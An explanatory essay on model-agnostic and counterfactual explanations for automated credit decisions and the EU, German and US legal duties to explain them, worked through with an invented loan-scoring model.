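# Model-Agnostic Explanations and Counterfactual Reasoning for Accountable AI

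## Automated decisions, black-box models and what an explanation is for

Model-agnostic explanation methods describe how a predictive model behaves by changing its inputs and recording its outputs. They don't need access to the model's internals, so they work on any model, including those that are kept secret by their owners or are too complex for anyone to read. Counterfactual explanations are the best-known kind for people affected by a decision. They identify what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, such as the income at which a lender would have granted a loan it refused.

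The demand for such explanations comes from the use of models to decide about people in credit, housing, hiring and policing. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) describes organisations that defer to the output of an automated system with little or no human input. Binns also reports that some online lenders have recorded how fast applicants scroll through the website and whether they use capital letters correctly, which is far from what a loan officer would once have looked at. Applicants rejected on such grounds can hardly guess why. The decision maker is the organisation that uses the model and is accountable for the outcome, and the decision subject is the person it decides about.

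### A refused loan

Suppose that Ana applies to a bank for a loan and the bank turns her down. The bank is invented, and its model is far smaller than a real one, so that anyone can check statements about it by hand. The model uses three features, that is, items of input data about a person: yearly income, savings, and whether the person missed a payment in the last year. With amounts in thousands of euros, the formula is

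score = income + 2 × savings − penalty

The penalty is zero for applicants with no missed payment. The penalty for a missed payment is 20 points if savings are below 5, and 5 points otherwise. The bank approves every application that scores 40 or more.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Missed payment | Penalty | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 4 | yes | 20 | 18 | refusal |
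| Bo | 40 | 10 | no | 0 | 60 | approval |
| Cem | 50 | 2 | no | 0 | 54 | approval |
| Dee | 35 | 8 | yes | 5 | 46 | approval |

Dee missed a payment too, but with savings of 8 she loses only 5 points for it, while Ana loses 20. Ana doesn't know this, because all she has is what she wrote on the form and the fact that the answer was no.

### What the bank owes her

The bank's position is usually called accountability. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) takes its definition from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Binns applies the same steps to a bank customer whose application an automated system has denied. The customer asks for a justification,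 and the bank explains how its system works and why it suits the purpose. The customer can accept or reject this explanation. If the customer rejects it, the bank might have to process the application again with a human agent, or face a sanction.

An explanation supplies only the early part of that exchange. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, because knowing why a system acted does not by itself reduce the imbalance of power between its operator and the people it affects. The paper also adds a final stage that most accounts leave out, in which the judgement leads to changes in the system. The forum can be the customer, a regulator, a manager or a group that commissions an audit. Accountability in this sense is the decision maker's duty to give reasons, submit to checking and correct errors. The bank has this duty regardless of who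 wrote the software, and in some places the law sets part of it.

Binns asks which reasons Ana has to accept at the final step. The bank may point to the past success of its modelling technique, and she may doubt that other people's repayment records are evidence about her. If the bank's standards always prevail, the exchange becomes a compliance formality, but if hers always do, she can veto even an accurate and carefully built model. Binns's answer draws on public reason, the idea in political philosophy that those who hold power over others must justify its use by principles that all reasonable people could share. This rules out a justification that only the bank's own statisticians find persuasive, though people will still disagree about whether a lender may judge one person by the statistics of others.

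### Black boxes and queries

A black box is a model that someone can query but whose inner workings are secret or too complex to follow. Mittelstadt includes both secrecy and complexity in the definition in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, and the two problems call for different remedies. The loan model is a black box to Ana only because the bank withholds it; she could easily follow the formula. If the bank replaced it with a large neural network, publishing the model would help her very little, and the bank's own staff would have almost as much trouble following it. Banks also have reasons to withhold their models. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists trade secrets, other people's privacy and the worry that applicants will game the system.

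Query access means being able to choose inputs and see the model's outputs. Raising Ana's savings from 4 to 5 thousand euros, with everything else unchanged, increases her score by 17 points, from 18 to 35. The same change for an applicant who is like Ana but never missed a payment increases the score by only 2 points, from 38 to 40. Someone can learn from these four queries, without seeing the formula, that the penalty for missed payments depends on savings.

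How much a query reveals depends on what the model returns. An investigator who sees only "approve" or "refuse" would miss Ana's jump, because 18 and 35 both lead to refusal. Access is also uneven. The bank can run as many queries as it likes, an auditor can run those the bank permits, and Ana has in effect made only one, her own application.

Model-agnostic methods work from queries alone, while model-specific methods use the internals of one type of model. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) offer both kinds for estimating each feature's share in an output. One estimator runs on any model, and faster ones use the structure of linear models or neural networks. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for model-agnostic methods in general in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. A bank that uses such methods can compare candidate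 models with the same tool, pick whichever predicts best, and later replace it without teaching staff a new kind of explanation. It can also phrase explanations in terms that people understand when the features are unreadable, as with the strings of numbers that many language systems use in place of words.

Many model-agnostic methods test a random sample of altered inputs, and *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) warns that their results can vary with the sample. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that some settings require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may then be unacceptable or even illegal. They would also accept a readable model where a few well-chosen features predict as accurately as a complex one. A bank that actually used the three-feature formula could publish it. Model-agnostic methods matter when the bank will not publish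 its model or when publishing it would not help.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a population, and a local explanation accounts for its output in one case. "A missed payment lowers the score by 5 to 20 points" is a correct global statement about the loan model, but it is of little use to Ana, who needs to know that a missed payment lowered her score by 20. Applying that local explanation to Dee would be misleading.

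### What "counterfactual" means

A counterfactual says what would have happened if something had been different. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 analysis, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true, roughly, when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. A separate line of work starts from the questions people ask. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews evidence that "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", which is easier to answer because the answer need only cover the difference between the two cases. Ana wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, and a reply doesn't have to explain all of credit scoring.

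Wachter and colleagues turned this into a format for explaining automated decisions. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed constant. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. Ana would have scored exactly 40 with an income of 52 and nothing else changed. Savings of 7.5 would also have been enough, since they add 7 points directly and cut the penalty from 20 to 5. Both explanations are true, so a bank that gives her only one has chosen between them.

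Such statements concern only the model. The definition deliberately leaves out whether Ana could actually raise her savings without working longer hours, which would change her income too. Wachter and colleagues present this as an advantage because the bank can produce the explanation without revealing the model's internal logic or having a theory of what causes what.

### Where the methods came from

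The oldest of these techniques predate the debate about accountability and were designed for models too large to read. In *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), Friedman introduced partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one feature varies, and noted that they could help interpret any "black box" prediction method. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the error rose. In data on 435 members of the US Congress, shuffling the values for a single vote tripled the error in telling Republicans from Democrats. Both methods are global, meaning that they describe a model's behaviour across many cases. LIME, a widely used local method, explains one case at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fitting a simple model to a black box's outputs for inputs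 close to the case in question. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods share one mathematical form, and proposed SHAP, which divides an output among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Wachter and colleagues, also publishing in 2017, started from data protection law and wrote for the person affected by a decision, whereas most earlier work had served the people who build models.

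### Three purposes, three kinds of information

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or obtain a better one later. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) instead divide the purposes of explanation into justification, recourse and contestability, and argue that information that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

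Justification concerns the use of the model as a whole, such as whether a score of 40 separates people who repay from people who do not, and whether there is a good reason to quadruple the penalty for a missed payment when savings are low. Neither can be judged from Ana's own score. The evidence lies in the model's track record and the choices behind its design. Because assessing that evidence takes expertise, Huang and Grote give developers, auditors and the decision maker the job of showing that the model is reliable and fair. The public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. A model can have a good track record for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing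 to do with either subject. Huang and Grote cite Dishaw (2025) for a different view of justification, that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision.

Recourse is a decision subject's ability to get a better decision in future through their own actions. Ana needs a change she can make, and she may be able to reach savings of 7.5 but not an income of 52. Huang and Grote point out that this purpose assumes a lot of goodwill, because the person takes for granted that the refusal was proper and that the advice is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does. Neither assumption is safe if the bank has made a mistake.

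Contestation means demanding that the bank review or reverse a past decision because it was wrong. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable when the person has information that can serve as a basis for that demand. They require evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, rather than the stronger evidence needed to overturn the decision. If the missed payment in Ana's file actually belongs to another customer, proof of that should trigger a review, but without the penalty she would score 38 and the bank would still refuse her. If the error was instead in the savings figure, and she really had 8, her score would be 41 and the refusal would be overturned, even with the missed payment still counted. In either case she needs the record that the bank used, which advice to earn 52 does not contain.

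The information a person needs for a complaint differs even more from what they need for recourse when the complaint is about discrimination. Such complaints tend to involve features such as race, gender or age, which recourse cannot use because a person cannot easily change them. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes. The division is less clear for faulty records, where a person may have reason both to dispute a feature and to improve it, as with Ana's savings.

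Recourse also presumes cooperation, while a person who contests a decision faces an organisation that may prefer to keep the error hidden. Huang and Grote place the burden of detecting the error on the decision subject, so Ana must find a mistake in a file that the bank holds. This is hard to reconcile with accountability as Binns describes it, which requires the decision maker to justify the decision.

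## Establishing what explanation the law requires

Whether Ana can demand an explanation depends on where she lives and how the bank reached its decision. In the European Union, any right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Newer EU laws on consumer credit and AI add to it. The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, but it has no general federal right to have an automated decision explained. To judge an explanation against any of these laws, someone has to establish whether the law covers the decision, what the explanation must contain, who owes it to whom, and what the decision maker may keep secret.

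### Decisions the law covers

Article 22 of the GDPR in principle forbids organisations to make fully automated decisions about people if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 covers Ana's refusal if the bank's system automatically sends the letter whenever a score is below 40. It does not apply if a loan officer reads each file and sometimes overrules the score. According to guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018, the article still applies if the officer just signs whatever the system proposes.

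The article allows fully automated decisions when a contract with the person makes them necessary, when a law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let Ana obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in the non-binding preamble, and lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right.

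How serious the effect must be is also open to argument. A Bavarian appeal court asked in 2025 whether the contract concerned an important part of the person's life, and whether the person was unable to get the service elsewhere, even on clearly worse terms. By that standard, many refusals would fall outside the article.

The largest penalty for breaching it came in 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the case, explains that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human took part in them, and that they significantly affected drivers because a blocked driver earns nothing. This applied to temporary blocks for suspected fraud and to both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. *Dutch DPA fines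 Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, reports that the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. According to a news report on Euronext, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021.

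### When one company scores and another decides

Uber both ran the system and made the decisions, but in lending, different companies often do these two jobs. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to pay. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), began with a woman whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

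The German court that referred the case saw that this argument would leave her with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that the court relied on the finding that a poor SCHUFA score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

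This made the agency's duty depend on how lenders behave, which applicants can't observe. The Bavarian appeal court still put the burden of proof on the applicant, reasoning that the agency could not observe the lender's process any better than the applicant could.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the problem in four parallel cases on 21 October 2026. The claimants had asked SCHUFA how it arrived at their scores. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), SCHUFA had already sent them the data it held and tables of the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data used. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had largely sided with the claimants. SCHUFA won its appeals in all four cases, which now go back to Dresden for a new hearing.

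*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes a new rule of evidence that favours rejected applicants. If a lender turns someone down shortly after receiving their score from SCHUFA, courts will presume that the score was the cause, so the applicant no longer has to obtain the bank's internal documents. The Dresden court must now examine each score separately. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

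However, the court granted the fuller explanation only to people for whom a score has had real consequences. Someone who is curious, or who wants to check their score before applying for a flat, cannot demand it. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to control one's own data into a way of limiting damage after it has happened. The objection is serious for anyone whose file contains a mistake, because that person has to lose a contract before learning how much the mistake mattered. The judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

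### Laws with a lower threshold

Two newer EU laws cover decisions in which a human takes part. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so it would cover Ana even if a loan officer had made the final decision. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, but it excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, and consumers rely on the national laws that implement it. Germany's implementing law added a new rule on scoring to the country's data protection act, also in force since 20 November 2026. In February 2026 the industry association Bitkom (2026) criticised the draft for banning all use of address data in scoring.

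Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of AI systems, gives people a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act. That list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a human decides with the help of a model and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply.

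The date from which people can use Article 86 is harder to determine. The act originally set 2 August 2026 for both this right and the duties on high-risk systems in Annex III, but the EU has since moved those duties to 2 December 2027. In the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, the postponement covered Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording its date did not move. But Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in Section 1, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to apply to. Ana would do better to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive in the meantime.

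### What the explanation must contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and to be told its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same kind of information, without being asked, when they collect data. Because this happens before any decision is made, the information can only be general.

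In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what "meaningful" requires in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator had turned away a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled that this did not let her understand how her score had been produced. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more since the ruling.

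CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

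The bank's model is small enough that Ana could learn everything from the expert's list. She would see that the bank had used an income of 30, savings of 4 and a missed payment, and that these had contributed 30, 8 and −20 points. She would also see from the intervals that the penalty changes when savings reach 5. For a model that uses hundreds of features, the same kind of list would fill many pages and would not help most readers understand the decision.

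The CJEU chose a different standard. According to its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise or intelligible explanation. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, although the court did not use the term.

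Earlier guidelines from the EU's regulators said that organisations need not disclose the full algorithm. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the court went further, holding that disclosing a complex formula does not meet an organisation's duty. According to the headnotes published by Data Protection Hub, a full description of every step is not enough either.

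The court offered the counterfactual as a suggestion, and it is doubtful that a counterfactual alone would be enough. Suppose the bank truthfully tells Ana that it would have approved her with an income of 52. She learns how different data would have changed the result, but not which of her data the bank used or how. In particular, she does not learn that the bank used her missed payment, or that this lowered her score more than anything else. To meet the standard, the bank would have to list the three features and state that the missed payment lowered her score by 20 points because her savings were below 5. It could then add that savings of 7.5 would have been enough.

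German law is now moving in the same direction. Rijo reports that where a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against each other. The types include past payment defaults, recent credit applications and the length of credit history. SCHUFA's tables already contained the ratings, so the claimants mainly lack the weights. They will also have to redraft two of their requests because the court found them too vague.

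The wording differs slightly in the newer laws. Under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Those elements would include what the loan officer added, which a method that queries only the model could not reveal.

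### Who owes the explanation, and to whom

The GDPR places the duty to explain on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. If Ana's bank runs its own model, she asks the bank. If the bank refused her because of a SCHUFA score, she asks SCHUFA about the score and the bank about anything it decided for itself. Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty on the organisation that uses the system, even if another company built it. A bank that buys a model therefore has to make sure before signing the contract that it will be able to explain the model's output.

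The explanation has to suit the person who receives it. Article 12 of the GDPR requires concise and intelligible information in plain language, so a report that satisfies the bank's statisticians can be too technical for Ana. Regulators are entitled to far more than the account of one decision that Ana receives. Article 58 lets them obtain all the information they need for their work, so they can examine the model itself, and Article 5 requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that its processing is lawful, fair and accurate.

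### What may remain secret

When organisations refuse to explain a model, they usually claim that it is a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A credit-scoring formula can meet all three conditions. Under the GDPR's preamble, the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but organisations must not withhold all information in order to protect them.

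Austrian law had gone further and generally barred access that would compromise a business secret. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A company that wants to protect a secret must now give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Viennese expert had requested. Regulators' staff are bound by professional secrecy, and courts can restrict who sees confidential documents.

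The company therefore no longer decides alone what counts as secret, although the applicant may still not get the formula. The Federal Court of Justice applied the same principle to SCHUFA. According to Rijo, the judges rejected the general claim that explaining how the agency weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. SCHUFA can still argue that a particular detail is secret, but it has to give its reasons to the court in Dresden. In 2018, it had refused the applicant in the CJEU case by citing trade secrecy, and the regulator in Hesse did not overturn the refusal.

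A counterfactual explanation reveals much less about a model than a list of its weights does. If the bank tells Ana that savings of 7.5 would have been enough, she learns one point at which the decision changes, but nobody could reconstruct the formula from it. An organisation that gives such explanations to thousands of applicants reveals more, because people can compare them.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

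American law is narrower in scope but more specific in what it requires. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. This applies whether a human or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the principal reasons and normally gives the lender 30 days to respond to a complete application. The lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, which is roughly all Ana has been told.

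According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The lender could therefore give Ana only "missed payment" and "savings" as reasons, without telling her that the two are connected or how much she would have to save.

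The commentary also suggests ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose its reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In the loan example, only Dee, who scored 46, is in that group. Compared with her, Ana loses 15 points on the missed payment, 8 on savings and 5 on income. The lender may instead use the average of all applicants. Compared with the average of Ana, Bo, Cem and Dee, Ana loses 13.75 points on the missed payment, 8.75 on income and 4 on savings. A bank that gives two reasons would therefore name the missed payment and savings under the first method, or the missed payment and income under the second, and both letters would be acceptable.

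The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote warned that lenders who use approximate explanation methods must be able to check the methods' accuracy, which may be impossible with some models. Circular 2023-03 told lenders not to pick the closest reason on the bureau's sample list if it was not the real one. If someone's shopping habits had counted against them, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

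In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal changed neither the act nor Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's guidance on what this means for a black-box model. In November 2025 the bureau proposed amending Regulation B, chiefly to end liability for practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. The amendments would not change the duty to give reasons, but they would reduce what applicants could do with those reasons.

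Colorado has passed a broader law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's 2024 AI act. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing and credit. After an adverse outcome, the organisation must describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. The person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to review the decision.

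| Duty | Trigger | Content | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to state a view and to contest | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The same kind of decision, when the person asks | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Clear explanation of the assessment, and a review on request | 20 November 2026, through national law |
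| AI Act, Article 86 | Adverse decision based on output from a high-risk system in Annex III | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the original act; practical effect before 2 December 2027 uncertain |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Refusal of credit or other adverse action | Specific principal reasons | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that an automated system materially influenced | Plain-language account of the decision and the system's role, correction of data, human review | 1 January 2027 |

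### Whether technical explanations can meet these duties

When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, they argued that the GDPR gave people no binding right to have an individual decision explained. They recommended that organisations provide counterfactuals anyway, including for favourable decisions and those in which a human had taken part. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) argued that Articles 13 to 15 do create such a right, and that information is meaningful if it enables a person to use their other rights. The CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports Selbst and Powles's view that the right exists, but the explanation it requires is close to what Wachter and colleagues had recommended.

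In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) reject the use of explanations that a separate method produces after a black box has made its decision. They argue that such explanations often cannot guide people's actions, do not reveal the actual reasons for the decision, and give no basis for moral or legal judgements such as blame. People who ask for transparency get a plausible story about the model instead. Babic and Cohen would rather have lawmakers choose openly between a model that people can understand and one that may predict better, and accept the drawbacks of whichever they choose.

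The criticism applies most clearly to LIME and similar methods, because they describe a simple stand-in for the black box. If the stand-in fits poorly, the bank has given Ana reasons that played no part in its decision. This would also breach Regulation B, because the bank would have named factors other than the ones it considered. A counterfactual, by contrast, describes the bank's real model, so anyone who can query the model can check it by entering savings of 7.5 and seeing whether the model approves the loan.

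However, a true counterfactual can still be incomplete. The bank chooses which counterfactual Ana receives, and it has an interest in choosing the one likely to raise the fewest questions. Babic and Cohen's point about actual reasons therefore still holds, in a weaker form. It supports requiring the bank to disclose the loan model's features and weights too, as the German court now does for decisive scores.

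Even a complete and accurate explanation would not show whether the decision was justified. A judge who gives reasons states a rule and shows that it applies to the facts, and the losing party can dispute both. An explanation of a model describes a rule that a computer derived from data, perhaps without anyone considering whether it is a good one. Ana can learn that her penalty was 20 points without learning why it wasn't 5. The commentary on Regulation B explicitly requires a lender to disclose the real reason even when the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness, as with the age of a car.

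The law does require a justification, but mostly one that the organisation gives to the regulator. The German provision on scoring that applied in the SCHUFA case, for example, allowed only data whose relevance the organisation could demonstrate by a scientifically recognised statistical method. Someone in Ana's position doesn't receive that demonstration. She can ask a regulator to examine it, but for that she needs to know which rule to complain about. The statement that savings of 7.5 would have been enough doesn't give her the rule, which is that the penalty quadruples when savings fall below 5.

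## Describing a model's behaviour across a population

A regulator who asks the bank to justify its model will want to know how the model treats applicants in general, and Ana's refusal alone can't show that. The bank's staff or an outside auditor can find out by querying the model about a large group of people. The methods below differ in what they change and what they measure.

### Giving everyone the same value

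To draw a partial dependence plot, the analyst takes a set of real people, gives all of them the same value of that feature, leaves their other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. Repeating this for a range of values produces a curve. For a feature value v and n people, the formula is

PD(v) = (1/n) × sum over all people i of f(v, other features of person i)

where f is the model. A missed payment has only two possible values, so the analyst needs just two averages.

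| Applicant | Score without a missed payment | Score with a missed payment | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 38 | 18 | 20 |
| Bo | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Cem | 54 | 34 | 20 |
| Dee | 51 | 46 | 5 |
| Average | 50.75 | 38.25 | 12.5 |

A missed payment lowers a person's score by 12.5 points on average, but each person loses either 20 points or 5. Subtracting the average from Dee's 51 points gives 38.5, which is below the pass mark of 40, yet the bank approves her. If everyone had missed a payment, the average score would also be below 40, but Bo and Dee would still get their loans. The missed payment changes the decision only for Cem.

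Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting a separate curve for each person, which they called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. It uses the same queries without the averaging:

ICE for person i at v = f(v, other features of person i)

The partial dependence curve is the mean of the individual curves. In one simulation, a feature raised the output for about half of the cases and lowered it for the rest. The individual curves clearly rose or fell, but the partial dependence curve was almost flat, as if the feature did not matter.

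Individual curves often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues also subtract each curve's starting value, so that they all start at zero. If an auditor did this for savings in the loan model, all four curves would rise by 2 points per thousand euros, but Ana's and Dee's would also jump by 15 points when savings reach 5 thousand euros.

### Shuffling a feature

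Breiman's shuffling method, now called permutation importance, measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The analyst needs people whose true outcomes are known, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay, and compares the model's error on them before and after the shuffle:

importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

Because a single shuffle can be lucky or unlucky, analysts usually average over many.

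Suppose Ana would have failed to repay and the other three would have repaid, so all four of the bank's decisions were correct. Shuffling the missed payments reduces accuracy from 100% to 87.5% on average over every possible shuffle, because only Cem's decision can change, and it changes half the time. Shuffling income has the same effect. Shuffling savings reduces accuracy to 75%, partly because savings also determine the size of the penalty.

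A real bank could not do this calculation for everyone, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Importance also has no direction, so savings can score high whether saving more helps or hurts. A feature can also change many decisions and still score close to zero, if those decisions are right as often as they are wrong.

### Fitting a readable copy

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. The analyst runs the complex model on many inputs, trains a short decision tree or a linear formula to reproduce its outputs, and interprets the surrogate instead. Unlike a collection of curves for single features, the surrogate roughly summarises the whole model. The analyst also has to report how often the surrogate and the complex model agree on new inputs.

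For the loan model, a surrogate might be the rule "refuse anyone who has missed a payment and has savings below 5, and approve everyone else". It matches the bank's decision for all four applicants, but four are too few to reveal two of its mistakes. It would refuse Ana if she earned 52, although the bank's model would approve her. It would also approve someone with an income of 20, savings of 5 and no missed payment, whom the bank's model would refuse with a score of only 30.

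### People who could not exist

Partial dependence and shuffling both change one feature while ignoring its connection to the others. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how that type of model happens to behave where it has no data.

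Hooker and Mentch tested how correlated features distort importance scores computed by shuffling. They simulated data from a known formula with ten features, two of them strongly correlated (0.9). When they trained random forests and neural networks on the data, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above three other features with exactly the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight 20% higher. With linear models trained on the same data, the ranking was correct. The error therefore comes from combining correlated features with a flexible model, which is the usual situation when someone needs a model-agnostic method.

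The bank's formula works the same way for any input, so impossible applicants would not distort it. They would still make an average less useful by including scores that no real applicant will receive.

One remedy is to restrict the shuffling, so that people receive only values that are plausible given their other features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three ways to do this and reports that they identify the important features far better than free shuffling. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether impossible inputs have inflated an importance score.

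Restricted shuffling, however, measures what a feature adds once the model has the others. If two features carry nearly the same information, both can score close to zero even though the model relies on them heavily. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses postcodes could wrongly conclude that it does not. Hooker and Mentch also suggest retraining the model without the feature, but an auditor who can only query the bank's model cannot do that.

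### Accumulated local effects

For curves, the best-known remedy comes from Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. Accumulated local effects (ALE) show how the output changes as a feature rises in small steps, using at each step only people who are already close to that value. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals that hold about equally many people. For each person, the analyst runs the model with the feature at the lower end and then at the upper end of that person's own interval. Averaging the differences within each interval gives

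rise across interval k = average over people in k of [f(upper end, other features) − f(lower end, other features)]

The curve's height at a value v is the sum of these rises up to v, shifted so that the curve averages zero over the population. Each person's value moves only within its own interval, so the inputs stay close to real people's data.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) compare the model's outputs for the same person at slightly different levels of savings, so that person's income cancels out. Averaging the outputs for people who really have a given level of savings would be simpler, but if people with large savings also tend to have high incomes, the resulting curve would mix the effect of income with the effect of savings.

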